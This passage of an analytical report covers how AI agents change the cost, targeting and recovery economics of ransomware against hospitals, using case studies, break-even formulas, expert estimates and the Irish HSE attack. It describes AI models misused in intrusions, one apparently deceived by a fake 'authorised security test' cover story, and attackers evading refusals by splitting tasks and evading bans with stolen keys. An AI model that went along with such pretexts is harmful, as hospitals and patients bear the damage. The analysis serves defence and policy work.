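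Some attackers paid very little for their agents. ShinyHunters affiliates stole the keys that victims used to pay for AI services, then used the victims' accounts to run their own attacks, in one case for about three weeks. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In the profit equation, stolen keys remove the price of the model from the attacker's cost, c, leaving mainly the time needed to supervise it.

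Some of the operations failed. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked around 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. The same criminal had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5–2.5 million for it.

Health care hardly appears in these cases. A Chinese-speaking espionage group's target list covered roughly 50 organisations in many sectors, including health care. The politically motivated hacker added stolen national health identifiers to a searchable database of personal information. None of the cyber operations that Anthropic describes involved encrypting a victim's files for ransom.

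### A ransomware affiliate in British schools

The case most similar to a hospital attack took place in schools. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, reports that an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into the network of a group of British schools. Like many hospitals, the schools had several connected networks that used the same ordinary office software. The affiliate worked almost entirely with tools already on the schools' computers and brought in the encryption program separately.

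Bitdefender believes that a person and a model shared the work. According to *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026), the human apparently picked the objectives, while the agent carried out repetitive tasks, interpreted the results and tried again when something failed. One of those tasks was to link the schools' separate user account systems so that an account from one school would work at another, a fiddly job that fails if one detail is wrong.

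The evidence is mostly timing. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command that failed and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a slightly altered version 49 seconds after that, then a complete rewrite using a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a command than to make a small change. Across nine retries, the gap was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker had changed. The attacker took minutes to begin new tasks, as if someone were reading the results and deciding what to do next.

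The attacker also made mistakes typical of a language model, such as contacting the schools' backup software in a way that did not match its manual. But Baciu can't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands and results back and forth by hand, in which case the model was a chatbot rather than an agent. The retries were somewhat slower than JADEPUFFER's 31-second correction, which would fit either a person copying commands or a slower model.

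ZeroFox had predicted something similar in August, expecting inexperienced criminals to experiment openly with fully autonomous attacks while established gangs used AI for parts of an attack and kept people in charge of the rest. Established gangs have good reason to be careful, because victims pay only if they believe the decryption key will work. ZeroFox had found no criminal markets selling ready-made kits for autonomous attacks. Sellers offered chatbots without safety restrictions (from about $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access) and stolen access to commercial models.

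ZeroFox also argues that the public cases understate what criminals can do, since the most capable gangs are the most likely to hide their tools. This is plausible but hard to disprove. When ZeroFox checked reports that well-known ransomware gangs had "confirmed AI agent integration," it traced them to marketing material and found them unsupported.

### What laboratory tests add

Ransomware 3.0, a prototype that researchers at New York University built in 2025, contains written instructions instead of ready-made malicious code. A language model follows these instructions to write new programs on the victim's machine, find valuable files, encrypt or copy them, and compose a ransom note. One complete run cost about $0.70 in commercial model fees.

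This figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the prototype starts on a machine that the attacker has already compromised. The researchers did not test whether it could break in, spread through a defended network or collect a ransom. It automates the encryption stage, which already needed little skilled labour. In August 2025, the security company ESET found a copy online and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It later emerged that the program was the university's experiment.

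Researchers have also studied adaptive worms, which would spread by themselves, as WannaCry did, but adjust to each machine they reach.

Tests on simulated company networks come closer to the work of an affiliate. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates new models, reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Guru and colleagues describe as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model completed a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished the exercise. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A hospital whose staff watch for intruders at night would be harder to attack, but many hospitals don't have such staff.

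Criminals may not have access to models this capable. Attackers in the cyber operations that Anthropic reported in September used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do than of what they have done.

### What the investigators could see

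The companies that reported these cases each saw a different part of the attack.

| Reporter | What it could observe | What it could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its users' instructions and Claude's actions | Work done with other companies' models, or payments that the criminal never mentioned to Claude |
| Sysdig | Code that the agent sent through the first compromised server | The agent's instructions, and how it got the database password |
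| Bitdefender | Commands on the schools' computers | The attacker's own machine, including any model on it |

Anthropic can best tell who decided what, because it can read the instructions given to its model. It can't say how common such attacks are, since criminals can use other models, including unmonitored ones that run on their own computers. Sysdig and Bitdefender can see attacks regardless of which model the criminal uses, but they have to infer the model's role from the traces it leaves. Both also sell defences against such attacks, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. These interests probably affect which cases the companies publish and how they describe them, but they don't make the accounts false, and the detailed timings in particular seem unlikely to be invented.

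Surveys of victims are much less useful here. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis, in which 84% of ransomware victims said that attackers had used AI. Most victims have no reliable way of knowing this. Even Bitdefender, which examined the schools' computers in detail, could not establish whether an agent or a person with a chatbot was responsible. A victim whose attacker used AI only to improve the wording of an email would also count towards the 84%.

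The same problem limits what anyone can conclude about attacks on hospitals. So many criminals use AI to write malware that at least one of the hospital attacks in 2026 probably involved it at some stage. But an autonomous agent could have taken part in one without the public finding out, because hospitals rarely publish the technical details of an attack and their investigators seldom get to see the attacker's machine.

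## How AI agents could change the number of attacks and the choice of hospitals

There is no confirmed case of an AI agent encrypting a hospital's systems, so any estimate of how agents will affect hospitals has to start from the attackers' costs. The break-even payment is again c / (q × p × (1 − f)), where c is the cost of an attempt.

### Smaller victims come into range

Suppose one attempt in ten gives the affiliate leverage (q = 0.1), a fifth of those victims pay (p = 0.2) and other criminals take a fifth of the money (f = 0.2). If each attempt costs $20,000, the affiliate needs an average ransom of $1.25 million to break even. If an agent cuts the cost to $500, an average of $31,250 is enough.

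These inputs are illustrative. The $20,000 figure represents a slow, careful intrusion by hand, with 500 hours of work at $40 an hour. The $500 figure is near the lowest plausible cost, because access to a network costs about $440 on average and the agent and its supervisor add to that. The other three inputs are easier to defend, because estimates from an earlier paper give almost the same break-even payments. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 6.4% of attempts on small firms succeed, about 30% of those victims pay, and the ransomware operator takes about 20% of the payment.

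Attackers commonly ask for 1–5% of a victim's annual revenue. At that rate, a ransom of $1.25 million corresponds to revenue of $25–125 million, and one of $31,250 to about $0.6–3 million, which is more like the revenue of a doctors' practice. The average US general hospital takes in more than $200 million a year, so it was worth attacking even at the higher cost. The lower cost of an attack matters most for small hospitals and clinics.

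How far the break-even payment really falls depends on what else changes along with the cost.

| Assumption | Break-even payment |
|---|---|
| Attempt costs $20,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Attempt costs $5,000 | $312,500 |
| Attempt costs $500 | $31,250 |
| $500, but the agent succeeds a fifth as often | $156,250 |
| $500, but only 10% of victims pay | $62,500 |
| $500, plus $5,000 of human work on each victim the agent compromises | $62,500 |

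An unreliable agent could still be profitable. The success rate, q, would have to fall from 10% to 0.25% to cancel the saving.

The last row may be the most important. Someone has to negotiate with the victim, prove that the key works and launder the money, and this work begins only after an attempt succeeds. If it costs n for each compromised victim, the break-even payment becomes

R = c / (q × p × (1 − f)) + n / (p × (1 − f))

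The second term doesn't depend on the cost of breaking in, and it is $31,250 when n is $5,000. Even if agents made breaking in free, victims who can pay only $10,000 would not be worth attacking. And if agents compromise more victims than an affiliate has time to negotiate with, the affiliate will presumably concentrate on the richest. Small hospitals are therefore much more exposed if criminals automate the negotiation as well as the intrusion.

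### Whether cheaper attacks mean more attacks

There is already some evidence that one person with an AI agent can do the work of several. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who, working alone with Claude in the spring of 2026, tracked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that probed foreign governments were undergraduates, though they were studying computing and one had worked at a security company. Agents also make it cheap to try old weaknesses on many machines, even though most will be secure.

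The obvious objection is that more attackers would be competing for the same money. A hospital's budget doesn't grow because attacks have become cheaper, and a victim of three attacks probably won't pay three times. But this limits the attackers' profits more than it limits the number of attacks. If newcomers keep joining until the average attempt only breaks even, then

N × c = M × (1 − f)

where N is the number of attempts in a year and M is the total that victims pay. With M fixed, halving the cost doubles the number of attempts. The human work on each victim weakens the effect. In the example above, it comes to an average of $500 per attempt, so the full cost falls from $20,500 to $1,000, and attempts rise about 20-fold instead of 40-fold. Neither figure is a forecast, since criminals would run out of suitable victims and reliable partners long before that. The point is that attacks can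 multiply without the attackers earning any more, while every extra hospital they encrypt still has an outage.

In 2025, gangs claimed more victims and their revenue per claimed victim fell by about 39%, which fits this pattern. If attackers were still breaking even, their cost per claimed victim must have fallen by a similar amount. But gangs may have claimed more victims partly because fewer victims paid. Agents can hardly explain most of the rest of the increase, since few of the criminals whom Anthropic banned up to March 2026 had used Claude to move through a victim's network.

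Hospitals don't fit the pattern so far, but the Health Management Academy's counts are too small to rule out anything but a large change. It counted 12 disruptive attacks in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026. If the true rate had risen by half, from 12 a year to 18, there would still be about an 8% chance of eight or fewer attacks in nine months. If the rate had doubled, the chance would be below 1%. So the rate probably did not double in those nine months, but a smaller rise could have gone unnoticed.

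### What experts expect

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of AI step by step. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts considered a scenario in which groups of about ten ransomware affiliates attack firms with roughly $10–50 million in annual revenue, stealing their data and encrypting their systems. The researchers did not ask about hospitals separately, but many small US hospitals probably have revenues of about this size.

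In the baseline, criminals get no useful help from AI. Ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing nine steps, including getting in (60%), running malicious software (50%), spreading through the network (65%) and encrypting the data (80%). Small improvements compound because an attacker has to complete every step. If AI raised each chance by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for example), the overall success rate would rise to 15%.

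Some of these numbers are little more than educated guesses. Gangs don't report failed attacks, so the researchers estimated the number of attempts in three ways. They got 150, 350 and 400 a year, and chose to use 200.

To estimate the effect of AI, the experts looked at tasks from two benchmarks, standard sets of problems for testing how well a model can hack. They then estimated each number in the scenario again, assuming that criminals had a model able to solve a given task. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then made their estimates a second time.

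The detailed results that Murray and colleagues publish come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, not from these nine people. The researchers prompted the model to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. The table gives the model's most likely values. The success rates come from multiplying the rates for the individual steps, as in the baseline, and the payments apparently cover only victims who pay.

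| | Without AI | With the best models of autumn 2025 | With a model that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking small firms | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Attempts that succeed | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Payment | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

Multiplying the first three rows gives about 130 successful attacks a year without AI, 280 with the models of autumn 2025 and 620 with the strongest model. These estimates are crude, because multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the most likely total, and because the ranges are wide. For the strongest model, the number of groups could plausibly range from 5 to 64. Models have improved a lot since autumn 2025, so the last column is probably the better guide to what attackers could soon do, if they can get such models.

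The human experts expected much more damage than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as much. The two groups' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance of getting into a network, differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, including how many groups would attack and how often, were up to 70% lower. The table may therefore underestimate the number of attacks. The human experts' higher estimates are also uncertain, because they disagreed with one another most about quantities.

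Their discussion is perhaps more useful than the numbers. Some of them thought that technical skill was not the main barrier to becoming an affiliate, because operators want partners they can trust. The LockBit gang asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. A beginner with an agent could use old, leaked ransomware instead, but a victim is less likely to pay a gang it has never heard of. Those who expected more attempts argued that the technical work takes most of an affiliate's time and that AI could do much of it. Others doubted that established gangs would want to attack much more often, because each attack raises the risk of attracting the police.

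Experts disagreed widely about how much AI agents would help with lateral movement. An agent that can work through hours of trial and error could help a great deal, but failed attempts can set off alarms. Several experts thought AI would help weaker groups more than strong ones. That might not change the total number of attacks much, since a few skilled criminals seem to account for most of the activity. One expert pointed out that eight initial access brokers account for 80% of the listings.

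The argument against expecting larger ransoms was that attackers already ask for what they think the victim can afford. One argument for expecting them was that ransomware aimed at health care might threaten to harm patients directly, and a hospital might pay far more to stop that than to recover its files.

The simulated experts expected more groups to attack small firms but hardly any more to attack large ones, which fits the break-even calculation. All of these estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the models and that defenders don't respond, both of which raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

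### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let a language model carry out an attack using a series of tools. Security teams developed them to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors have had incidents involving these frameworks, and that attackers run them on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers.

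The NCSC's description matches the economics fairly closely. The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. They don't exploit new kinds of weakness or give a typical attacker abilities that were previously out of reach. In the formula, they mainly reduce c. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now, which should keep q down at organisations that have someone monitoring their systems.

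According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework that currently gets the most attention. Artex was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October.

Three weeks before the NCSC's November warning, its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. He argued that AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, partly because AI helps them too. These fixes protect a hospital once it installs them, but until then they can show attackers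 where its flaws are, which is a risk for hospitals that update slowly.

Both statements could be true, because attackers may be using AI in many more attacks without carrying out many more in total. For example, if AI plays a part in 60% of attacks but criminals would have carried out three quarters of those anyway, only 15% of all attacks happen because of AI. The NCSC has not published the figures needed for this calculation, and its warning is not specifically about hospitals or ransomware. Other factors also affect the number of attacks, including a glut of stolen passwords and a growing number of gangs.

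The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that, in the longer term, AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It expects ransomware to be among the activities that grow in scale, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*. These forecasts deserve some weight because they come from people with access to secret intelligence, but outsiders can't check them.

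### Which hospitals attackers have hit

An attacker can choose a hospital and then look for a way in, or search widely for vulnerable systems and then find out who owns them. The best evidence on which approach attackers have used comes from McGlave and colleagues, who compared US hospitals that did and did not suffer a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021.

| | Attacked | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|
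| Average net operating revenue | $361 million | $222 million |
| Made a profit | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| Major trauma centre | 23.9% | 12.9% |
| Has an obstetric unit | 68.7% | 47.1% |
| In a rural area | 26.4% | 48.9% |
| Comprehensive electronic records | 72.9% | 74.4% |

McGlave and colleagues suggest that some attackers may have picked hospitals that could afford a large ransom, or that provide the kinds of care where delay is most dangerous. That is plausible, but large hospitals would be hit more often even if attackers didn't select their targets, because they have more staff who might open a malicious email, more machines connected to the internet and more suppliers. The study also compares one characteristic at a time, so hospitals with trauma centres or maternity wards may appear to be attacked more often only because large hospitals are more likely to have them.

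The revenue gap is modest. If a hospital's risk of attack rose in proportion to its revenue, the average attacked hospital would have revenue above $361 million, provided that the standard deviation of hospital revenues is more than about three quarters of their average. It very likely is, because hospitals range from 25-bed rural facilities to big-city trauma centres. The attackers of those years therefore seem to have had at most a mild preference for rich hospitals, which suggests opportunism more than careful selection.

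Attacked hospitals had about the same level of digital technology as other hospitals. This is weak evidence about their security, because a hospital can have excellent electronic records and poor defences. McGlave and colleagues also can't observe failed attacks, so they can't tell whether criminals tried some hospitals more often or succeeded there more easily. One attack on a hospital chain can count as many victims, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

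Small rural hospitals have the most to lose if attackers change which hospitals they choose. Based on the study's percentages, attackers hit about ten of some 1,340 critical access hospitals in six years, or 0.7%, compared with 4.8% of other hospitals. If the rates had been equal, about 64 critical access hospitals would have been attacked, and the total number of attacked hospitals would have been a third higher. McGlave and colleagues note that rural hospitals often have few IT staff and small security budgets, and that their patients are in poorer health and may have to travel further for other care.

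### How agents could change the choice of victim

With agents, attackers can search for security weaknesses with much less effort. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The victims were whoever had made that mistake. An affiliate who works this way doesn't need to decide whether a small hospital is worth the effort, because the affiliate has already done the work before finding out that the victim is a hospital.

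People still choose most targets and handle the money, but Anthropic expects lower costs to make previously marginal targets worth attacking and to encourage attackers to launch more attacks with less attention to each.

Attackers can also choose which hospitals to pursue after breaking in, and agents make that cheaper too. In the 2025 extortion campaign, the attacker used Claude Code to read victims' financial records and suggest how much to demand. Attackers had long based demands on revenue, which anyone can look up for a large hospital. Internal records also show how much cash the hospital has and what its insurance covers.

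Tailoring the ransom demand can make it profitable to attack a poor hospital. Suppose one hospital would pay up to $1 million and another up to $50,000. An attacker who demands $1 million from both is paid only by the first. An attacker who knows their limits can demand the most each would pay and collect $1.05 million. The small hospital is better off with a demand it can meet than with an impossible one, but the lower demand also makes the attack worth carrying out.

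Whether agents shift attacks towards small hospitals depends mostly on how much human attention each victim still needs. Affiliates will probably use agents to sort through their victims and pursue the rich ones if negotiation remains slow and manual, but they will have much less reason to leave anyone out if agents handle most of the negotiation.

### Whether an agent would spare a hospital

Some gangs have had rules about attacking hospitals but have not followed them reliably. LockBit told affiliates not to encrypt hospitals where damaged files could lead to deaths, but it allowed them to steal hospital data. In December 2022 an affiliate encrypted systems at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto anyway. LockBit apologised about two weeks later and offered the hospital a free decryption key. It later published patients' data from the hospital in Cannes. According to US government agencies,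 another gang, ALPHV, urged its affiliates to attack hospitals after police disrupted its operations in December 2023. ALPHV was behind the attack on Change Healthcare two months later.

A gang may have moral reasons for such rules, but it also has a business to protect, and an attack that endangers patients brings more attention from the police. An affiliate who earns most of the ransom and can move to another gang has less reason to care about this. A newcomer who uses an agent and leaked ransomware has no operator's rules to follow.

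An agent would usually recognize that it was in a hospital's network. Unlike a script, a language model can interpret file names, job titles and the contents of a database, and patient records are hard to mistake for anything else. But a compromised supplier's systems may contain little evidence that hospitals depend on it, and the attackers who disabled Düsseldorf's university hospital apparently thought they were attacking the university.

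An agent may notice that it is attacking a hospital and still continue. In the 2025 campaign, Claude handled stolen patient information under the cover story of an authorised security test. That story is hard to see through because hospitals do hire people to test their security, and a genuine tester would also find patient records. An affiliate could as easily tell an agent to look for hospitals first as to leave them alone. If told to leave them alone, the agent might follow the rule more consistently than a greedy partner would.

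### What AI companies can do to limit attackers

AI companies limit misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests, banning the users responsible, and restricting access to their most capable systems. Refusals work best when the request is obviously harmful. In an influence operation that Anthropic uncovered in the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. An intrusion is easier to disguise, since an attacker can split it into steps that each look like ordinary technical work.

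Bans come only after misuse, and some attackers can avoid them. When a criminal uses a stolen key, the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. The hacker who tracked 42 organisations rotated stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal use. Some agents can take over a victim's cloud systems in three hours, so a ban that comes after several weeks protects only later victims.

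Attackers who buy AI access on the illegal market may get a worse agent than they expected and lose accounts. One group sold discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords.

In the earlier example, these obstacles would have to be severe to make much difference. If bans and refusals doubled the cost of an attempt from $500 to $1,000, the break-even payment would rise from $31,250 to $62,500, which many hospitals could still pay. If they also stopped four out of five otherwise successful attempts, the break-even payment would rise to $312,500, and many small victims would no longer be worth attacking.

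Restricting access to the best models may therefore do more than banning attackers one at a time. Mythos is one of the models on which Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity, and the company says its safeguards greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging, though Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. The NCSC describes some of them as cheap and capable, and attackers can combine them with free frameworks that provide much of the other software an agent needs. A developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can modify it so that it no longer refuses. Once the weights are public, the developer can't ban a user or withdraw the model, and it never sees the attacker's instructions.

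## What recovery costs and how AI agents could change it

The damage from each ransomware attack, and most of its cost, depends on how long the hospital takes to recover. AI agents could make recovery slower or faster, because both attackers and technicians can use them.

### The parts of the bill

Published totals for the cost of an attack often leave out some losses. The table lists the main kinds of loss and how cyber insurance usually treats them, though policies differ a lot and all have limits.

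| Cost | What it includes | Usual insurance cover |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Care the hospital could not give or bill for | Covered after a waiting period of some hours |
| Investigation | Specialists who work out how the intruder got in and what they took | Covered, often only with firms the insurer approves |
| Rebuilding | Cleaning or replacing machines and restoring data | Restoration covered, but seldom better systems than before |
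| Overtime | Extra staff during the outage, and typing in paper notes afterwards | Partly covered |
| Lawsuits and fines | Letters to patients, lawyers, settlements and penalties | Mostly covered, except fines that the law does not allow anyone to insure |
| Ransom | The payment and the negotiator | Often covered where payment is legal, up to a lower limit |

A hospital may wait a long time for its insurer to pay. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* reports that Johnson Memorial, a hospital in Indiana, took nearly six months to return to near-normal operations after a ransomware attack in October 2021. Its chief operating officer said staff worked every day that October, sometimes for 12 or 14 hours. When the article was published, the insurer had still not paid a claim the hospital had submitted nearly two years earlier, and the annual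 premium had risen 60%. This is only one case, but a small hospital with little cash could be in serious trouble long before such a claim is settled.

### What an average hospital loses

The best estimate of lost revenue uses the same Medicare claims as the estimates of deaths. Neprash and colleagues found in their working paper that Medicare revenue fell by 19–41% in the first week of an attack, depending on whether the care was emergency, inpatient or outpatient. Patient numbers fell by less, 17–25%, so hospitals also earned less from each patient they treated, probably because they could not provide some services, such as scans and drug infusions.

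To convert this into dollars, the researchers used the average US general hospital, which had revenue of $228 million in 2019, or about $4.4 million a week. Inpatients brought in 57% of that, outpatients 31%, the emergency department 3%, and other services such as care after discharge 9%. With the estimated declines applied to these amounts, the hospital loses about $1.5 million, or 0.66% of annual revenue.

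Most hospitals have profit margins in the low single digits. At a margin of 3%, the loss would take more than a fifth of the year's profit. This assumes that the hospital's costs stay the same, which seems fair since the number of clinicians at work did not change, and that other patients stayed away as much as Medicare patients did. The full cost must be higher, because the calculation leaves out the investigation, the lawyers and the rebuilding.

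The published paper's abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, gives no figure for revenue, and the appendix by Neprash and colleagues plots the fall in revenue without converting it into dollars. The $1.5 million is therefore best cited as a working-paper estimate, though a new calculation would probably give a similar figure because the published version reports almost the same fall in patient numbers.

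Rural hospitals may lose a larger share of their income than urban ones. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) reports that outpatient visits fell by 35% at attacked rural hospitals in the first week, compared with 22% at urban ones. Emergency visits fell by only 10%, compared with 19% at urban hospitals, presumably because the nearest hospital with working computers was four to seven times as far away. The steeper fall was in outpatient visits, which small rural hospitals tend to depend on for much of their income.

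### Why the best-known losses are so much larger

Scripps Health, the San Diego system, reported that the 2021 attack had cost it $112.7 million by the end of that June, including $91.6 million in lost revenue. The lost revenue is about 60 times the Medicare estimate of $1.5 million for the average hospital, but the two figures agree quite well after adjusting for hospital size and outage length. Scripps takes in more than $3 billion a year, about 14 times as much as the average hospital, and its outage lasted four weeks. The average hospital lost about a third of one week's revenue. Multiplying $1.5 million by 14 and then by 4 gives $84 million.

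A 2020 ransomware attack left the University of Vermont Medical Center without its electronic records for about a month and cost about $65 million, by the hospital's own estimate.

Articles about the 2024 attack on Ascension often mention the chain's $1.8 billion operating loss for the whole financial year. The attack certainly cost Ascension a great deal, but the annual loss does not show how much, because the chain had lost about $3 billion the year before without any such attack.

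Large totals also get more attention because hospitals with short outages have little reason to publish their costs. But the Medicare average includes many attacks the public hardly noticed.

The widely quoted average downtime cost of $1.9 million a day seems far too high for a typical hospital. It appears in Comparitech's *On average, US healthcare organizations lose $1.9 million per day to downtime*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ransomware attacks cost healthcare $21.9B in downtime* reports that the average attack caused more than 17 days of downtime, which would bring the cost to about $32 million per attack. But the average general hospital takes in only about $625,000 a day, so it could not lose $1.9 million a day in revenue even if it closed completely. The daily figure may be right for large hospital systems.

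Sophos found an average recovery cost of $1.7 million across all industries in its 2026 survey, up 11% in a year. This includes downtime, staff time, equipment and lost business, but not the ransom. The median was $375,000. About a tenth of victims had costs above $5 million, and they account for roughly half of the average if each victim's cost is taken as the middle of the range Sophos reports. The median is more useful to a hospital estimating its own likely costs, and the average is more useful to an insurer. The median is exactly the middle of the range from $250,000 to $500,000, so Sophos probably asked for ranges instead of exact amounts, which would make these figures approximate.

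The newest figure specific to health care is an average recovery cost of $1.02 million, from Sophos' 2025 survey. The average was $2.57 million in 2024 and $2.2 million in 2023, according to Sophos (2024). Health care organisations also reported faster recoveries in 2025, with 58% back to normal within a week, compared with 21% in 2024. But a few huge bills can move the average a lot, so some of the fall in cost is probably chance. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026) reports that the average for US victims in all industries rose from $1.91 million to $2.51 million. None of these surveys covers organisations with more than 5,000 employees, so they leave out hospital systems like Scripps and Ascension.

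### Ireland had the key and still needed months

On 14 May 2021, a gang called Conti encrypted computers across Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, and demanded almost $20 million. The HSE refused to pay. To contain the attack, it shut down its entire network, including systems the gang had not touched, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's report *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

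Six days later, the attackers released a decryption tool for free. SC Media reports that this followed media attention to the stolen data. The tool worked, but the HSE's security contractor reverse-engineered it and built a new version, which technicians then had to load onto each device. The table shows the recovery progress reported in PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned.

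| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications fully restored |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% |

The auditor says decryption ended later, on 21 September, 130 days after the attack. By then, 1,075 of the HSE's 1,087 applications were working.

Recovery took this long partly because the HSE had no complete list of its applications. Staff had to find out during the crisis what each one did, who was responsible for it and which other systems it needed. About 350 IT staff looked after more than 4,500 servers and 70,000 other devices, and much of the work had to wait for the few people who understood how the systems depended on each other. Investigators also had to check systems for traces of the intruder before reconnecting them. Email problems continued long after the service was restored, leading to more than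 38,000 requests for help by late September.

The key was still very valuable. The HSE had begun restoring systems from backups before it arrived, but PwC thinks recovery without the key would probably have taken considerably longer. The HSE would probably also have lost some data, because the attackers had encrypted some of its online backups and it copied data to offline tape only occasionally. A small clinic can gain much more from a key. The Midwestern clinic that paid $435,000 was treating patients again within about three days of calling a negotiator.

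Ireland's HSE spent €51 million on the attack in 2021, according to the auditor: €17 million on outside specialists and suppliers, €14 million on extra costs in its hospitals, €13 million on hardware, and €7 million on other items such as software. The total leaves out the hours HSE staff spent on technical repairs and on keeping paper records and later typing them in. It also leaves out the costs of publicly funded hospitals that run themselves. One of these, Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, blocked the intruder before any encryption and put its extra costs at €512,000.

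In November 2024, the HSE (2024) reported a total cost of €102,099,792 to parliament, including legal costs. In June 2025, the HSE (2025) gave the same figure but described it as investment in cybersecurity. The total therefore seems to include improvements as well as repairs. The ransomware researcher Allan Liska had suspected the same of an earlier estimate in ZDNet's *Conti ransomware attack on Irish healthcare system may cost over $100 million*. The HSE also drew up a seven-year security plan costing €657 million, but it would have needed much of that work without the Conti attack.

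Even €102 million is less than 0.5% of the HSE's 2021 budget of nearly €22 billion. The average American hospital loses a larger share of its revenue in an attack, although the Irish outage was far worse. A tax-funded service loses little income when it cancels an appointment, so the harm falls on the patients who wait, and no account of the HSE's spending includes it.

### How agents could change the bill

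The evidence for AI agents' effects on recovery is uneven. In the table, "observed" means the effect happened in a real attack or in ordinary use, "tested" means researchers produced it in an experiment, and "conjectured" means it is only a reasonable expectation.

| Effect | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster spread | Raises costs | Observed in data theft and tested on simulated networks, but conjectured for hospitals |
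| More damage to backups | Raises costs | Conjectured |
| Lost keys and destroyed data | Raises costs | Observed in the JADEPUFFER attack on a database |
| False claims of theft | Raises costs | Conjectured, though JADEPUFFER's agent made a claim that nobody has verified |
| Several intruders at once | Raises costs | Observed with human attackers, conjectured for agents |
| Faster investigation | Lowers costs | Conjectured for hospitals |
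| Faster rebuilding | Lowers costs | Conjectured |
| Faster code repair | Lowers costs | Observed in software companies, conjectured for hospital recovery |

The Conti attack on Ireland's health service, the HSE, shows why speed could matter. The attackers got into an HSE computer on 18 March, reached the servers on 7 May and encrypted them on 14 May. In the last week, several hospitals and a security supplier noticed suspicious activity. Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health acted on their warnings and stopped the attack on their own networks, while the HSE wrongly concluded that the threat was coming from Beaumont. If an AI agent had done the final week's work overnight, Beaumont might not have had time to act.

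PwC considered the Conti attack relatively simple and thought its effects could have been much worse if the ransomware had spread by itself or destroyed data on a large scale. But faster spread doesn't raise the recovery cost in proportion to the number of machines encrypted. The HSE, for example, also had to switch off and check healthy systems. Faster spread adds the most cost for a hospital that would otherwise have confined the attack to one department.

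Damage to backups could be more expensive. In the earlier invented example, a hospital with good backups recovered in 11 days and one without them in 25. The extra 14 days would cost $2.8 million at $200,000 a day, a rate close to the average loss implied by the Medicare study ($1.5 million over a week). An agent could search for every copy of the data, including ones a hurried affiliate would miss. It could also make mistakes, as the attacker in the British schools case did when contacting the schools' backup software.

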